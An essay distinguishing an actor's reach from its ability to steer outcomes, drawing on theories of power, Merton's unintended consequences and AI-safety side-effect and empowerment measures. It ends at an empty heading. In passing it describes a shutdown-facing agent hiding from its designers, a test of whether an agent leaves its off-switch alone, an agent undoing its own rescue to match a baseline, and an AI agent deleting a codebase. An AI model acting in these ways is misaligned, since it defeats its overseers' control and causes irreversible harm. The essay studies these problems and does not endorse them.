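# Power over outcomes and the power to steer them toward intended goals

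## Affecting an outcome versus bringing about the one intended

Power, in the broadest sense, is the ability to make a difference to what happens. Philosophers and social scientists have long argued over whether that is enough, or whether an actor has power only to the extent that it can make happen what it wants. An actor can easily have the first ability without the second. Within a minute, a visitor with a hammer in the control room of a chemical plant can cause production to stop, valves to fail, and perhaps a town downwind to evacuate. An experienced operator can also change a great deal, but she can hold a reactor at a set temperature, raise output by five per cent, or shut one line and leave the others running, and she gets these results nearly every time she tries. The visitor may be able to cause changes as large as hers, but he has almost no control over which changes occur.

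When an organization, a state or an artificial intelligence (AI) system becomes more capable, it may produce more unintended consequences or fewer, depending on whether its power to affect outcomes or its ability to steer them toward its goals has grown. These two abilities need separate names because the difference matters to anyone deciding how far to trust such an actor.

### Reach and steering

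*Reach* is how much an actor changes, or could change, in the world, whether or not it intends the change. *Steering* is how reliably an actor brings about the outcomes it intends. The visitor has plenty of reach but almost no steering over how the plant runs. If he only wants to wreck the control room, though, his steering is excellent, because he will succeed. A claim about steering therefore means little without a list of aims. The operator's advantage is that she can reliably achieve many different aims.

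The words "or could change" matter because power is a capacity, which its owner may never use, as Lukes (2021) insists in *Power A Radical View*. He names two mistakes people make about this. They commit the "exercise fallacy" when they count only visible uses of power, such as votes won. They commit the "vehicle fallacy" when they treat the sum of the means of power, such as money or weapons, as the power itself. The visitor has reach even while the hammer is still in his bag, but the number of hammers in a warehouse is a poor guide to what their owner could do with them.

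An *unintended effect* is a result of an action, good or bad, that the actor did not aim for, even if the actor foresaw it. The *unintended share* is the fraction of an actor's effects that are unintended, weighted by how much each effect matters. *Capability* is how well an actor performs tasks when it tries, and it usually combines reach and steering. For example, an operator who passes a harder licensing test may have learned to run a bigger plant or to run the same plant with fewer mistakes, and the test result alone isn't enough to tell which.

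Many agents also act on behalf of a *principal*, a person or body whose intention may differ from the agent's. For example, the company that owns the plant is the operator's principal. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its principals intend. It concerns which outcome the system pursues, so a well-aligned system can still fail to bring about the intended one.

### Where the definitions of power fall

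John Locke's definition of power is at the reach end. In a passage of 1690 that Lukes quotes, Locke defined having power as being "able to make, or able to receive, any change", and Lukes extends this to include the ability to resist change. Neither version requires intention, so the visitor qualifies as fully as the operator does. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* discusses another definition, on which power is the ability to restrict outcomes. On that definition the visitor may even have more power than the operator, because smashing a plant's controls restricts what it can do next more thoroughly than almost any other act.

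Russell (1938), in *Power*, took the opposite view and defined power as "the production of intended effects". This definition is almost entirely about steering. Oddly, it gives equal power to two factories that each deliver everything their owners want, even if one does so cleanly and the other unintentionally poisons a river, because only intended effects count. The definition does make power roughly quantitative, since an actor that achieves many intended effects has more power than one that achieves few. But Russell admitted that the comparison fails when people succeed at different things. If two artists both want to paint good pictures and become rich, and one paints the good pictures while the other gets the money, there is no way to tell which had more power.

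The political philosopher Brian Barry added a baseline, which Russell had left out. In his account, as set out in *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005), power is the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction the actor desires. Barry splits an actor's success into two parts. "Luck" is the probability, *p*₀, that the actor gets what it wants without trying. If trying raises that probability to *p*₁, "decisiveness" is the increase, *p*₁ − *p*₀.

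Suppose a mining company has a 90 per cent chance of getting a permit if it does nothing and 92 per cent if it lobbies, while a residents' group has a 10 per cent chance of getting a park if it does nothing and 60 per cent if it campaigns. The company gets its way far more often, yet its effort adds only two percentage points, while the residents' effort adds fifty. Anyone who measures steering by success rate alone will credit the company with control it does not have. The difference can also be negative, when an actor's efforts make the result it wants less likely. Barry speaks only of an increase, but the negative case matters too, because such an actor can affect the outcome but steers it worse than if it had done nothing.

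Barry holds that an actor has more power the wider the range of opposing preferences it can overcome, so being decisive on one occasion is not enough to show power. Lukes and Haglund illustrate the point with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide more closely with those of the United States than Costa Rica's do, the outcomes Mexico wants will occur more often, but this makes it luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful.

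Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea within rational choice theory, uses several definitions, some of which describe reach and others steering. His "outcome power" is an actor's ability to bring about, or help bring about, outcomes. This definition doesn't mention intention, so taken alone it describes reach. His "social power" is the ability to change other people's incentives *deliberately* in order to bring about outcomes, which is steering through other people. He defines power in general by how probable it is that an actor who acts will get what it wants, across all the possible worlds that differ from ours only in what everyone else prefers. This definition also describes steering, and it includes Barry's test of opposition.

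Dowding also holds that some groups enjoy "systematic luck": society's structure regularly delivers what they want without their having to act. Capitalists are his main example. Elected governments protect investment for their own reasons, and capitalists benefit. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians simply by carrying on business as normal, whether or not they mean to, and that calling this luck treats a product of laws and political choices as if it were not political. Distinguishing reach from steering resolves much of the disagreement. Dowding has a good test for steering, which is whether the group could respond if someone challenged its interests. A merely lucky group could not. Lukes and Haglund are right about reach, because an investor can change a government's tax policy without thinking about it.

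Peter Morriss distinguishes *affecting* what happens, which is making some difference to it, from *effecting* something, which is accomplishing a preference, an intention or a plan. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) builds on this distinction. In one of its examples, a man takes out his wallet to give alms, and a thief who sees it robs him. The man affected what happened, because his gesture was one of the causes of the robbery, but nobody would say that he exercised power to get himself robbed. If he were instead an undercover police officer showing the wallet to draw out a known mugger, he would have effected the robbery, even though the gesture and the robbery were the same. In Abizadeh's other example, a would-be leader orders a crowd to march and gets a loud refusal. She caused the refusal, and it might even count as a successful exercise of power on a literal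 reading of Robert Dahl's well-known formula, that A has power over B so far as A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do.

Abizadeh borrows a stranger case from Roman comedy. A household god has arranged things so that whenever a master tries to treat his slave badly, he treats her well, and vice versa. The master has as much reach as ever but never gets what he wants. Then he works out the pattern, starts aiming at the opposite of what he prefers, and gets his way every time. Only his knowledge has changed, so the case shows that steering can go from nothing to nearly perfect while reach stays the same.

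Abizadeh argues that someone can effect an outcome without affecting it. In Abizadeh's example, a farmer who needs rain today has a rainmaking machine and will switch it on if no rain comes. It rains by itself. She has caused nothing, but Abizadeh counts the rain as something she effected because she had made sure of it. Barry would presumably call it luck. Abizadeh's answer is more useful for judging steering, because the farmer would have got rain even on an otherwise dry day, while a neighbour without a machine would not.

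In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert says that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. This is close to steering, but it doesn't mention desire. He excludes what a person does merely as a physical object, such as displacing water by accidentally falling into a pond. Under this definition, causing an outcome isn't enough to have power over it. The visitor may well cause the town to evacuate, but he can't determine whether it does, because that depends on which valve happens to fail. He therefore has little power over the town, though he does have power over the control panel, since he can determine whether it survives.

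Some writers count unintended effects as part of power. Lukes gives the examples of important people who induce deference without meaning to, pollsters who sway elections by accident, and investment decisions that close off opportunities for strangers. He counts such effects as power if the actor could have foreseen them, because he wants to hold the powerful responsible. He grants that effects that frustrate the actor's own intentions may be a sign that it lacks control over events. Abizadeh adds people who go ahead despite by-products they regret, such as members of the upper classes whose actions foreseeably help keep others poor. These are good reasons to hold powerful actors responsible for such by-products, but the by-products are still not aims, so they belong under reach.

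### Unintended, unforeseen, unwelcome

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the study of side effects its modern form in a 1936 essay, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He defined purposive action as conduct that involves motives and a choice between alternatives. Its consequences, strictly defined, are those elements of the resulting situation that would not have occurred without the action. The essay lists five reasons why people fail to foresee consequences, including ignorance and error. In later work Merton used "unanticipated" and "unintended" interchangeably, and most of social science has followed him.

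Unintended effects are different from unforeseen ones, and confusing the two hides a large class of effects. An actor cannot have intended an effect it did not anticipate, but it may foresee an effect, not want it, and go ahead anyway. A doctor who prescribes a drug expects side effects in some patients and weighs them against the cure. China's one-child policy is an example on a national scale. The government wanted slower population growth, but many families wanted a son, and by 2010 the country was recording 118 boys for every 100 girls at birth. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that officials had anticipated the shortage of girls, although commentators often describe it as unforeseen. She also found that officials kept the subject out of public debate and stifled research on it.

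This complicates the hope that smarter actors will have fewer side effects. Better foresight lets an actor predict side effects that would otherwise have surprised it, but whether it then avoids or accepts them depends on what it cares about and what the alternatives are. An actor could come to foresee every effect of its actions while the share it doesn't intend stays the same.

An unintended effect is not necessarily bad, as Merton said explicitly in 1936. The standard example of a good one, which the online economics library Econlib also uses, is Adam Smith's "invisible hand", by which people who seek only their own gain promote the public interest. Intended effects can also be harmful. The assassins in Abizadeh's thought experiments intend every death they cause. A low share of unintended effects is therefore evidence of control, but harm has to be assessed separately.

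### What to settle before comparing two actors

Whether an effect counts as intended depends on whose intention is used to judge it. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes so well that they kill a troublesome police officer without telling him there was a problem. The henchmen intended the killing, while the godfather did not know of it but would have wanted it. If they had instead misread him and he did not want the officer dead, they would still have achieved exactly what they intended, but the same killing would be a disastrous unintended effect relative to his intentions. Abizadeh also describes a devout tyrant whose only objective is to carry out the directives of a religious adviser, and who is indifferent to what becomes of his subjects. What happens to them is a by-product for the tyrant but may be exactly what the adviser intended. An evaluation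 of any agent, human or artificial, that reports "unintended effects" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose intention it means.

Power is easier to rank over a particular set of outcomes than overall. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, ranked United States senators by their power over particular kinds of legislation, on foreign policy and on tax and fiscal policy. To show why overall rankings are harder, Lukes imagines two government ministers, one who can push through a single policy but loses on everything else, and another who can win on several issues. The second has more power only if other things are equal, and the single policy may be the one that matters. Comparing them requires some weighting of outcomes, and Lukes acknowledges that the weights are value judgments. No neutral unit can compare his power to move air when he speaks with a judge's power to impose a death sentence.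 The unintended share has the same problem, since it also weights effects by how much they matter.

The specification should also include the circumstances. Lukes distinguishes what an actor can do only under present conditions from what it could do under a range of conditions. An operator who has worked only quiet shifts may have an excellent record but very little of the more general ability.

How well an actor seems to steer outcomes also depends on the period measured. Intended effects tend to come early, because people usually act for the sake of something fairly near, while further consequences keep accumulating. The one-child policy, for example, looks better steered over its first few years than over forty. A comparison that follows one actor for a month and another for a generation will make the second look worse at steering, whether or not it is.

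Even with all this settled, two difficulties remain that Merton raised in his 1936 essay. One is determining which effects to attribute to an action. Merton's examples included how far Prohibition was responsible for the spread of organized crime in the United States, a question that requires some view of what would have happened without it. The obvious test is whether the result would have happened without the actor, but this fails when several actors contribute and no single one is needed. Abizadeh imagines three assassins who push a car over a cliff with the victim inside, when any two of them would have been enough. If any one of them had been absent, the car would still have gone over, so by this test, none of them caused the death. One repair is to ask whether an actor's contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Each assassin passes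 that test, because his push and one other are enough together but the other is not enough alone, and each gets partial credit.

Merton's other difficulty is establishing what the purpose was. Actors revise their aims after the fact, like the rider in his essay who is thrown from his horse and says he was simply dismounting. This makes them look better at steering outcomes than they were. People facing blame have the opposite motive and may deny intending a result they had planned. Merton thought purposes were easier to establish for formal organizations than for scattered individuals, because organizing usually involves stating a purpose. An aim written down before the action is much better evidence than one supplied later, though a written aim can hide a different one.

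### Two predictions

On one view, greater capability brings greater control. An actor that performs tasks better will usually also predict better, choose more suitable means and notice its mistakes sooner. If so, the share of its effects that are unintended should fall as its capability rises, and the actors to worry about are the half-competent ones, who can start things they cannot manage.

On the rival view, an actor's power to affect outcomes grows faster than its ability to control them. Each new power affects more people and systems, and the knowledge needed to predict all their responses grows faster than the actor's own. Econlib describes a general form of this idea, the "law of unintended consequences", which holds that the actions of people, and especially of governments, always have some effects that nobody foresaw or intended. Scholars of international politics call a related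 puzzle, in which strong states fail to get what they want, the "paradox of unrealized power". If the rival view is right, the most capable actors should produce the most unintended results.

People who hold these views do not always disagree. A claim about control is most naturally about the share of an actor's effects that are unintended, while a warning about consequences is often about the total amount of unintended effects. If an actor's reach grows quickly, the share could fall while the total rises in the same year. The two views conflict directly only when both concern the share, or both concern the total, for the same intention, outcomes and period.

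## Measuring reach and steering separately

To test either prediction, an evaluator needs one number for reach and another for steering. Researchers in information theory, cybernetics and AI safety have proposed three kinds of measure that help. Side-effect measures compare the world after an action with how it would have been if the actor had done nothing. Empowerment measures how far an actor's choices could determine what happens. Optimization power measures how small a target the actor hits. The differences between them are easy to see in a world small enough to work through by hand.

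The world has eight states, numbered 1 to 8. It begins in state 1 and stays where it is until someone acts. Three agents each get a copy of it. The *scrambler* has a single action, which moves the world to one of the eight states at random. The *expert* has eight buttons, one for each state, and knows which is which. The *newcomer* has the same eight buttons with the same fixed effects, but doesn't know what any of them does. All three want state 5.

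### How much an action changes

The most direct measure of reach compares the outcomes an action makes likely with those that inaction would have made likely. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* after the action, and *q*(*s*) is its probability had the agent done nothing, then

change = ½ Σ |*p*(*s*) − *q*(*s*)|

where the sum runs over all the states. The result lies between 0, when acting makes no difference, and 1, when acting moves all the probability elsewhere.

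In the eight-state world, inaction makes state 1 certain. The scrambler makes all eight states equally likely, so its change is 7/8. The newcomer presses a button blindly, which produces the same spread of outcomes and the same score. The expert moves the world to state 5 for certain and scores 1. The scores are nearly equal, although only the expert reliably gets what it wants. An expert that already wanted state 1 would leave the world alone and score 0, even though its steering is perfect.

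AI safety researchers have refined this kind of measure because they want machines to avoid wrecking things that their designers forgot to mention. Some changes matter far more than others, and one way to tell them apart is to ask which options an action destroys. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from reachability, *R*(*x*; *y*), which is 1 if the agent can certainly get from state *x* to state *y* and 0 if it cannot. (A discount can make slow routes count for less.) They then compare the current state *s* with a baseline state *b*:

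relative reachability penalty = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

This is the average loss of reachability over all *N* states *y*. Without a discount, the expert gets no penalty for moving to state 5, because it can always press another button and go back. But if state 8 is a pit with no way out, the expert can reach all eight states from state 1 and only the pit from inside it, so the penalty for falling in is 7/8. A cruder measure checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, so it gives a robot that breaks one vase the same maximum penalty as a robot that breaks a hundred.

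Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the best total score the agent could still expect on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty for an action is

attainable utility penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|

and the agent receives its task reward minus a scaled multiple of this penalty. It pays for gains in ability as well as losses, which looks odd until one considers an agent that is about to be shut down. Hiding from its designers would increase what it could achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide for free.

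Turner and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to get past a crate without jamming it in a corner. They generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect. But a simple version of the agent failed a test of whether it would leave its off-switch alone, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

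The choice of baseline also causes problems, as Krakovna and colleagues show with examples involving a conveyor belt. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent penalized for every departure from it will take sushi off the belt to stop a hungry diner from eating it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt will collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since that is what would have happened without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes both faults, as long as the comparison extends far enough ahead to include delayed effects. A programmer choosing a baseline therefore faces Merton's difficulty of deciding which effects to attribute to an action.

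None of these penalties measures what the agent intended. Breaking eggs for an omelette and breaking a vase on the way across a room both close off options. In Krakovna and colleagues' scheme, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through the vase does not. The designer separates intended from unintended effects by choosing the reward and the weight on the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the attainable utility method by adjusting that weight while the system runs. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone must still decide which outcomes are undesirable.

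### How much an agent could determine

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, in which actions are the messages sent and later states are the messages received. An agent's empowerment in state *s* is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), where *I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*)

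*H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely states, for example, have an entropy of 3 bits. *I* is mutual information, here the amount by which knowing the action *A* reduces uncertainty about the resulting state *S*′. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, since empowerment concerns what the agent could do. *Empowerment* (2013) points out that the choices that achieve this maximum differ from the ones an agent seeking empowerment would make.

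The scrambler has no empowerment, because its action leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about the state and knowing that it acted removes none of them. The expert has 3 bits of empowerment, because knowing which button it will press narrows eight possible results to one. The newcomer also has 3 bits, since its buttons work just as well.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes an agent with zero empowerment as one whose actions do nothing. The scrambler is a counterexample because it does a great deal, but no choice available to it changes the result. Empowerment therefore covers only the part of reach that depends on choice. It also includes choices the agent doesn't know how to make, so it doesn't measure steering either.

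*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. The newcomer's objective empowerment is 3 bits, but its subjective empowerment over a single press is zero because it believes each button is equally likely to lead to any outcome. If it invented labels for the buttons and trusted them, its subjective empowerment would be 3 bits, but it would still miss its intended outcome seven times in eight.

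Empowerment also has practical drawbacks. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that calculating it exactly is known to take a lot of computation, and that influence counts only if the agent can observe it. This second limitation matters for unintended effects. If a factory poisons a river and never samples the water, the poisoning adds nothing to its empowerment. Turner and colleagues also object that the figure depends on how the designer encodes the actions, which should be irrelevant.

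A much larger problem is that an agent can have a lot of empowerment over things nobody cares about. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) construct a case in which a robot assists a person who has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can either let her flip seven switches that have no bearing on any goal, while blocking every route to the goals, or freeze the switches and let her reach whichever goal she likes. The first option gives her 9 bits of empowerment and the second about 3.7, so a robot that maximized her empowerment would choose the first.

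They compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that comes much closer to steering. For each candidate goal *g*, let *C*(*g*) be the probability that the agent would attain *g* if it tried. The agent's power is then

power = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

where a larger exponent ζ gives more credit for reliability. With ζ = 1 and the eight states as goals, the expert has log₂(8 × 1) = 3 bits, while the newcomer and the scrambler both have log₂(8 × ⅛) = 0. This separates the expert from the newcomer, which objective empowerment cannot do. It is also sensitive to crossed wires. In one example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person with two possible goals attains whichever she pursues 90 per cent of the time. If someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal delivers what pursuing the other used to, she never attains her goal, although an observer could tell what she wanted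 just as well as before. The slave owner in Abizadeh's Roman comedy was in the same position until he worked out the pattern.

How often the two measures diverge depends on the environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes, and ranked them by empowerment and by a score based on how attainable the goals were. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This probably overstates the agreement between the two measures, because every outcome in the simulation was a possible goal and none of the connections were crossed.

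### How small a target an agent hits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an agent's preferences and asks how improbable its success would have been by chance. The formula is

optimization power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ number of all outcomes)

An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target exerts about 20 bits. The expert always reaches the one state it wants out of eight, so it exerts 3 bits each time. If the newcomer cares only about state 5, it scores 3 bits when it reaches that state and 0 when it misses, because all eight states are at least as good as a miss. It reaches state 5 once in eight tries, so it averages 0.375 bits, the same as the scrambler.

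| | Scrambler | Expert | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the distribution of outcomes | 0.875 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of reaching the target on the first try | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Average optimization power on the first try (bits) | 0.375 | 3 | 0.375 |

Even the 0.375 bits come entirely from luck, and luck can produce a higher score. If the scrambler ranked all eight states from best to worst, it would average 1.09 bits without steering at all. One good result is therefore poor evidence of steering. An evaluator should set many different targets and subtract the score expected from chance, much as Barry subtracts luck from success.

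The formula needs two inputs, a way of counting outcomes and a preference ordering, and a careless or motivated evaluator can get almost any answer by adjusting them. If someone divides state 5 into eight finer states, all equally welcome to the expert, there are fifteen outcomes, eight of them on target, and the expert's score for the same button press drops from 3 bits to 0.91. The preference ordering is just as easy to manipulate. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so a mind that supposedly wanted that sequence would appear to have exerted 30 bits. Yudkowsky replies that attributing preferences to something is justified only if the improvement in predictions outweighs the added complexity.

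Readers of the essay raised other objections. One was that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, so the measure doesn't isolate intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with the bits exerted in a single domain. The objection matters less for measuring steering, since an actor that buys its results still gets them. Another reader complained that the formula leaves out the number of attempts. This objection is more serious, as the newcomer's case will show. Fifteen years later, researchers still had no standard measure. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) compared several candidates in the hope that someone could do for optimization what Claude Shannon had done for information.

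### What retries and feedback add

The newcomer does much better if it can try again. If it sees and remembers which state each press produces, it never has to repeat a button that failed. Its chance of having reached state 5 then rises by one eighth with each press, and it gets there after 4.5 presses on average. Without memory it would need 8 on average, and about a third of the time it would still not have reached state 5 after eight presses. Once it has tried seven different buttons, it can identify the last one by elimination and knows as much as the expert. Only its knowledge has changed, since its empowerment was 3 bits from the start.

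Optimization power for the final result is 3 bits whether the agent went straight to state 5 or found it on the eighth press. But the newcomer makes 3.5 wrong presses on average before finding it, and other people may have to live with the results. If state 8 is the pit, the newcomer has an even chance of falling in before it finds state 5. An agent can use retries to turn reach into steering only while its mistakes are reversible, so the options that relative reachability tracks matter to the agent's own future control as well as to bystanders.

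A bigger control panel makes the newcomer worse off at first. With sixteen states and sixteen unlabelled buttons, its empowerment rises to 4 bits, but its chance of success on the first press falls to one in sixteen, and it now needs an average of 8.5 presses to find the right button. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* makes the general point that a wide range of actions is no use to an actor that cannot select the right one, and that selection gets harder as the range grows.

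### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Even an expert may have too few responses for the situations they face. The best-known statement of this limit is the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Suppose a controller is trying to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. A table can show the possibilities, with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and the resulting outcome in each cell. Assume no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives different outcomes. The controller sees the disturbance and picks one cell from its row.

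With 32 kinds of disturbance and 8 responses, the controller has to use at least one response for four or more disturbances. The cells for those disturbances are in the same column, so they hold at least four different outcomes, whatever strategy the controller uses. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 5 and the responses have a variety of 3, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 2.

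A stronger actor might have 16 responses but, by doing more, create 128 kinds of disturbance. It would then face at least 128 ÷ 16 = 8 outcomes. Although it has twice as many responses as the weaker actor, its minimum number of outcomes is also twice as high. It would need 32 responses to bring that minimum back down to four. But the figure of 128 is an assumption. With 64 kinds of disturbance, the stronger actor's minimum would be four, the same as the weaker actor's, and with 32 it would be two. Under the law, how the two minimums compare depends on whether new powers increase disturbances proportionally more than responses.

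The assumption about columns also fails often. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses) − *K*

where *V* is variety in bits and *K* is the variety that buffering removes. Thick walls keep a house's temperature steady through many changes in the weather without anyone responding to them. One bit of buffering would lower the weaker actor's minimum from four outcomes to two. People often quote a stronger version of the law, on which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects that version and offers a bacterium as a counterexample. It has only two actions, to move about at random more or to do so less, and this is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poison. It resembles a scrambler that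 can stop when it likes where it has landed.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the principle "a limited tautology" that may lead designers to miss better options. That seems fair, since the arithmetic is certain once the table satisfies the assumption, but whether a real table satisfies it has to be checked empirically.

### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

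Ashby's controller sees every disturbance perfectly, but real ones have limited information. In Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a letter published in 2000, the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much that information can be worth. They compared open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system, with closed-loop control, which uses feedback. Their bound is

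Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*)

Δ*H*(closed) is the reduction in uncertainty about the system's state that a feedback controller achieves, and Δ*H*(open) is the largest reduction possible without feedback. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the information that the controller *C* has about the system's initial state *X*. Each bit of this information can reduce uncertainty by at most one bit more than the best control without feedback.

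Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch achieves nothing, because a flipped random switch is still random. One that can see the switch can flip it only when it is at 1, so it always ends at 0. That controller has one bit of information and removes one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it has 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty. A controller that could force the switch to 0 from either position would need no information.

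A controller needs a continuing supply of information to stabilize a chaotic system. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd studied the logistic map, a simple equation whose values jump about erratically, and used a controller that made small corrections to hold those values near an unstable point. Every correction available to the controller increased uncertainty, so at each step it had to gather at least as much information as the system's own motion destroyed. In one simulation, they switched the controller on at step 50, and the erratic motion returned as soon as they switched it off at step 150.

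The bound is compatible with *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023), though the two can seem to conflict, because the 2023 piece describes a case where a single bit of observation unlocks arbitrarily many bits of optimization. For example, a safe might have a hidden two-way switch and a dial with 1,024 settings, both starting at random. An actor guesses the switch's position and chooses a dial setting, and the dial moves only if the guess is correct. Without seeing the switch, the actor removes 5 bits of uncertainty about the whole system. After seeing it, the actor removes 10, so one bit of observation adds five bits of optimization. But the bound in Touchette and Lloyd's fuller paper uses the best open-loop result over every possible starting condition, including one where the switch's position is already known. The open-loop result in that condition is 10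 bits, so the bound allows up to 11. An evaluator who assumes that one bit of observation adds at most one bit of optimization from any single starting condition can badly underestimate how much a little knowledge helps an actor that already has the means to use it.

Reducing uncertainty is only part of steering, as Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge. A button that always sends the world to state 6 removes all uncertainty about the outcome, but it is useless to someone who wants state 5.

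### From eight states to a firm or a country

Both limits assume a fixed list of states, a fixed set of responses and known effects for each response. Touchette and Lloyd's limit also requires the probability of every starting state. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) explains that their limit covers a single action, and that repeated actions need separate treatment because the controller accumulates information over time. Engineers can often meet these conditions for a motor or a thermostat, but nobody has a complete list of states, responses and effects for a bank or a government.

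The first obstacle is counting a system's possible states. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, argued that a very large system has no unique behaviour apart from a given observer, because each observer tracks different variables. He pointed out that someone could reduce a whole economy going through a trade cycle to two states, boom and slump. The economy would then have one bit of variety, while for a tax office that tracks every firm it has millions. Any figure for a finance ministry's steering would therefore depend mostly on which variables the analyst had picked. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, describes applying the law to institutions and nations as "more art than science".

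People also adapt to what an actor does. When a ministry introduces a new tax rule, accountants look for ways around it, which creates kinds of disturbance that did not exist when the ministry listed its responses. Variety also does not measure how much outcomes matter. Eight room temperatures within one degree of each other have more variety than the two outcomes of peace and war, so leftover variety can be low even when an unintended effect is very large.

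An evaluator can use the reasoning behind these results even without the numbers. Suppose a bank doubles its range of products but leaves its risk department unchanged. Ashby's argument gives a reason to expect looser control, unless the new products carry few new risks or the bank has buffers, such as extra capital, to absorb them. To check, the evaluator could compare the bank's results with the aims it wrote down in advance, and count how many attempts each success took. Failed attempts need a separate entry that notes which ones the bank could undo.

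## When growing power produces more unintended effects, and when fewer

How much an actor changes without meaning to depends on how much it changes altogether and on how much of that it intended:

total unintended effect = reach × unintended share

Reach must be measured here in a unit that can be added up, such as dollars or hectares weighted by importance, rather than in bits, as in the eight-state world. It must also include only the reach the actor uses. Suppose a mining company's effects come to 10 units and 20 per cent of them are unintended, for a total of 2 unintended units. The company then grows until its effects come to 100 units, and it gets so much better at its work that the unintended share falls to 5 per cent. The unintended total is now 5 units, so the people downstream live with two and a half times as much unintended effect, even though the share is a quarter of what it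 was.

At a reach of 100, the company would need a share of 2 per cent just to get back to where it started. In general, if reach grows from *R*₁ to *R*₂ while the share goes from *s*₁ to *s*₂, the total falls only if

*s*₂ ÷ *s*₁ < *R*₁ ÷ *R*₂

so the share has to fall by a larger factor than reach grows. Showing that control improves with capability is therefore not enough. If every tenfold increase in reach cuts the share to a quarter, the total goes from 2 to 5 to 12.5 and keeps rising, even as the share approaches zero. If every tenfold increase cuts the share to a twentieth, the total goes from 2 to 1 to 0.5. And if the share has a floor, perhaps because nobody could predict one effect in a hundred, then past a certain size the total grows in step with reach.

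The total for unintended effects includes welcome surprises as well as harm, and it excludes everything the actor meant to do. The company's intended effects rose from 8 units to 95. Someone who shares in those gains may well think they justify 3 more units of side effects, but the people downstream may not share in them.

### Rare losses and losses nobody can undo

Multiplying the number of losses by their size gives the same total for a thousand losses of one unit as for a single loss of a thousand units. But people can often recover from the small losses and may never recover from the large one.

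A hypothetical clerk in a records office makes a mistake in one action out of five, and each mistake takes 1 unit of work to fix, an average of 0.2 units per action. An automated system makes a mistake only once in 10,000 actions, but because it has access to the whole archive, each mistake takes 1,000 units to fix. Its average is 0.1 units per action, so it looks twice as good. In a trial of 1,000 actions, the clerk would make about 200 mistakes, while the system would have a 90 per cent chance of making none. Over 10,000 actions, the system would have a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake.

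If nobody has a copy of the archive, the average matters much less than the chance of losing it at all, which depends on both how often the system acts and how careful it is each time. A system that becomes ten times as careful per action but acts a hundred times as often is roughly ten times as likely to lose the archive in a given week, as long as the chance is small. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) says incidents of this kind happened because the agents had tools for irreversible actions, such as sending emails, executing code and modifying databases.

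### Capability times coherence

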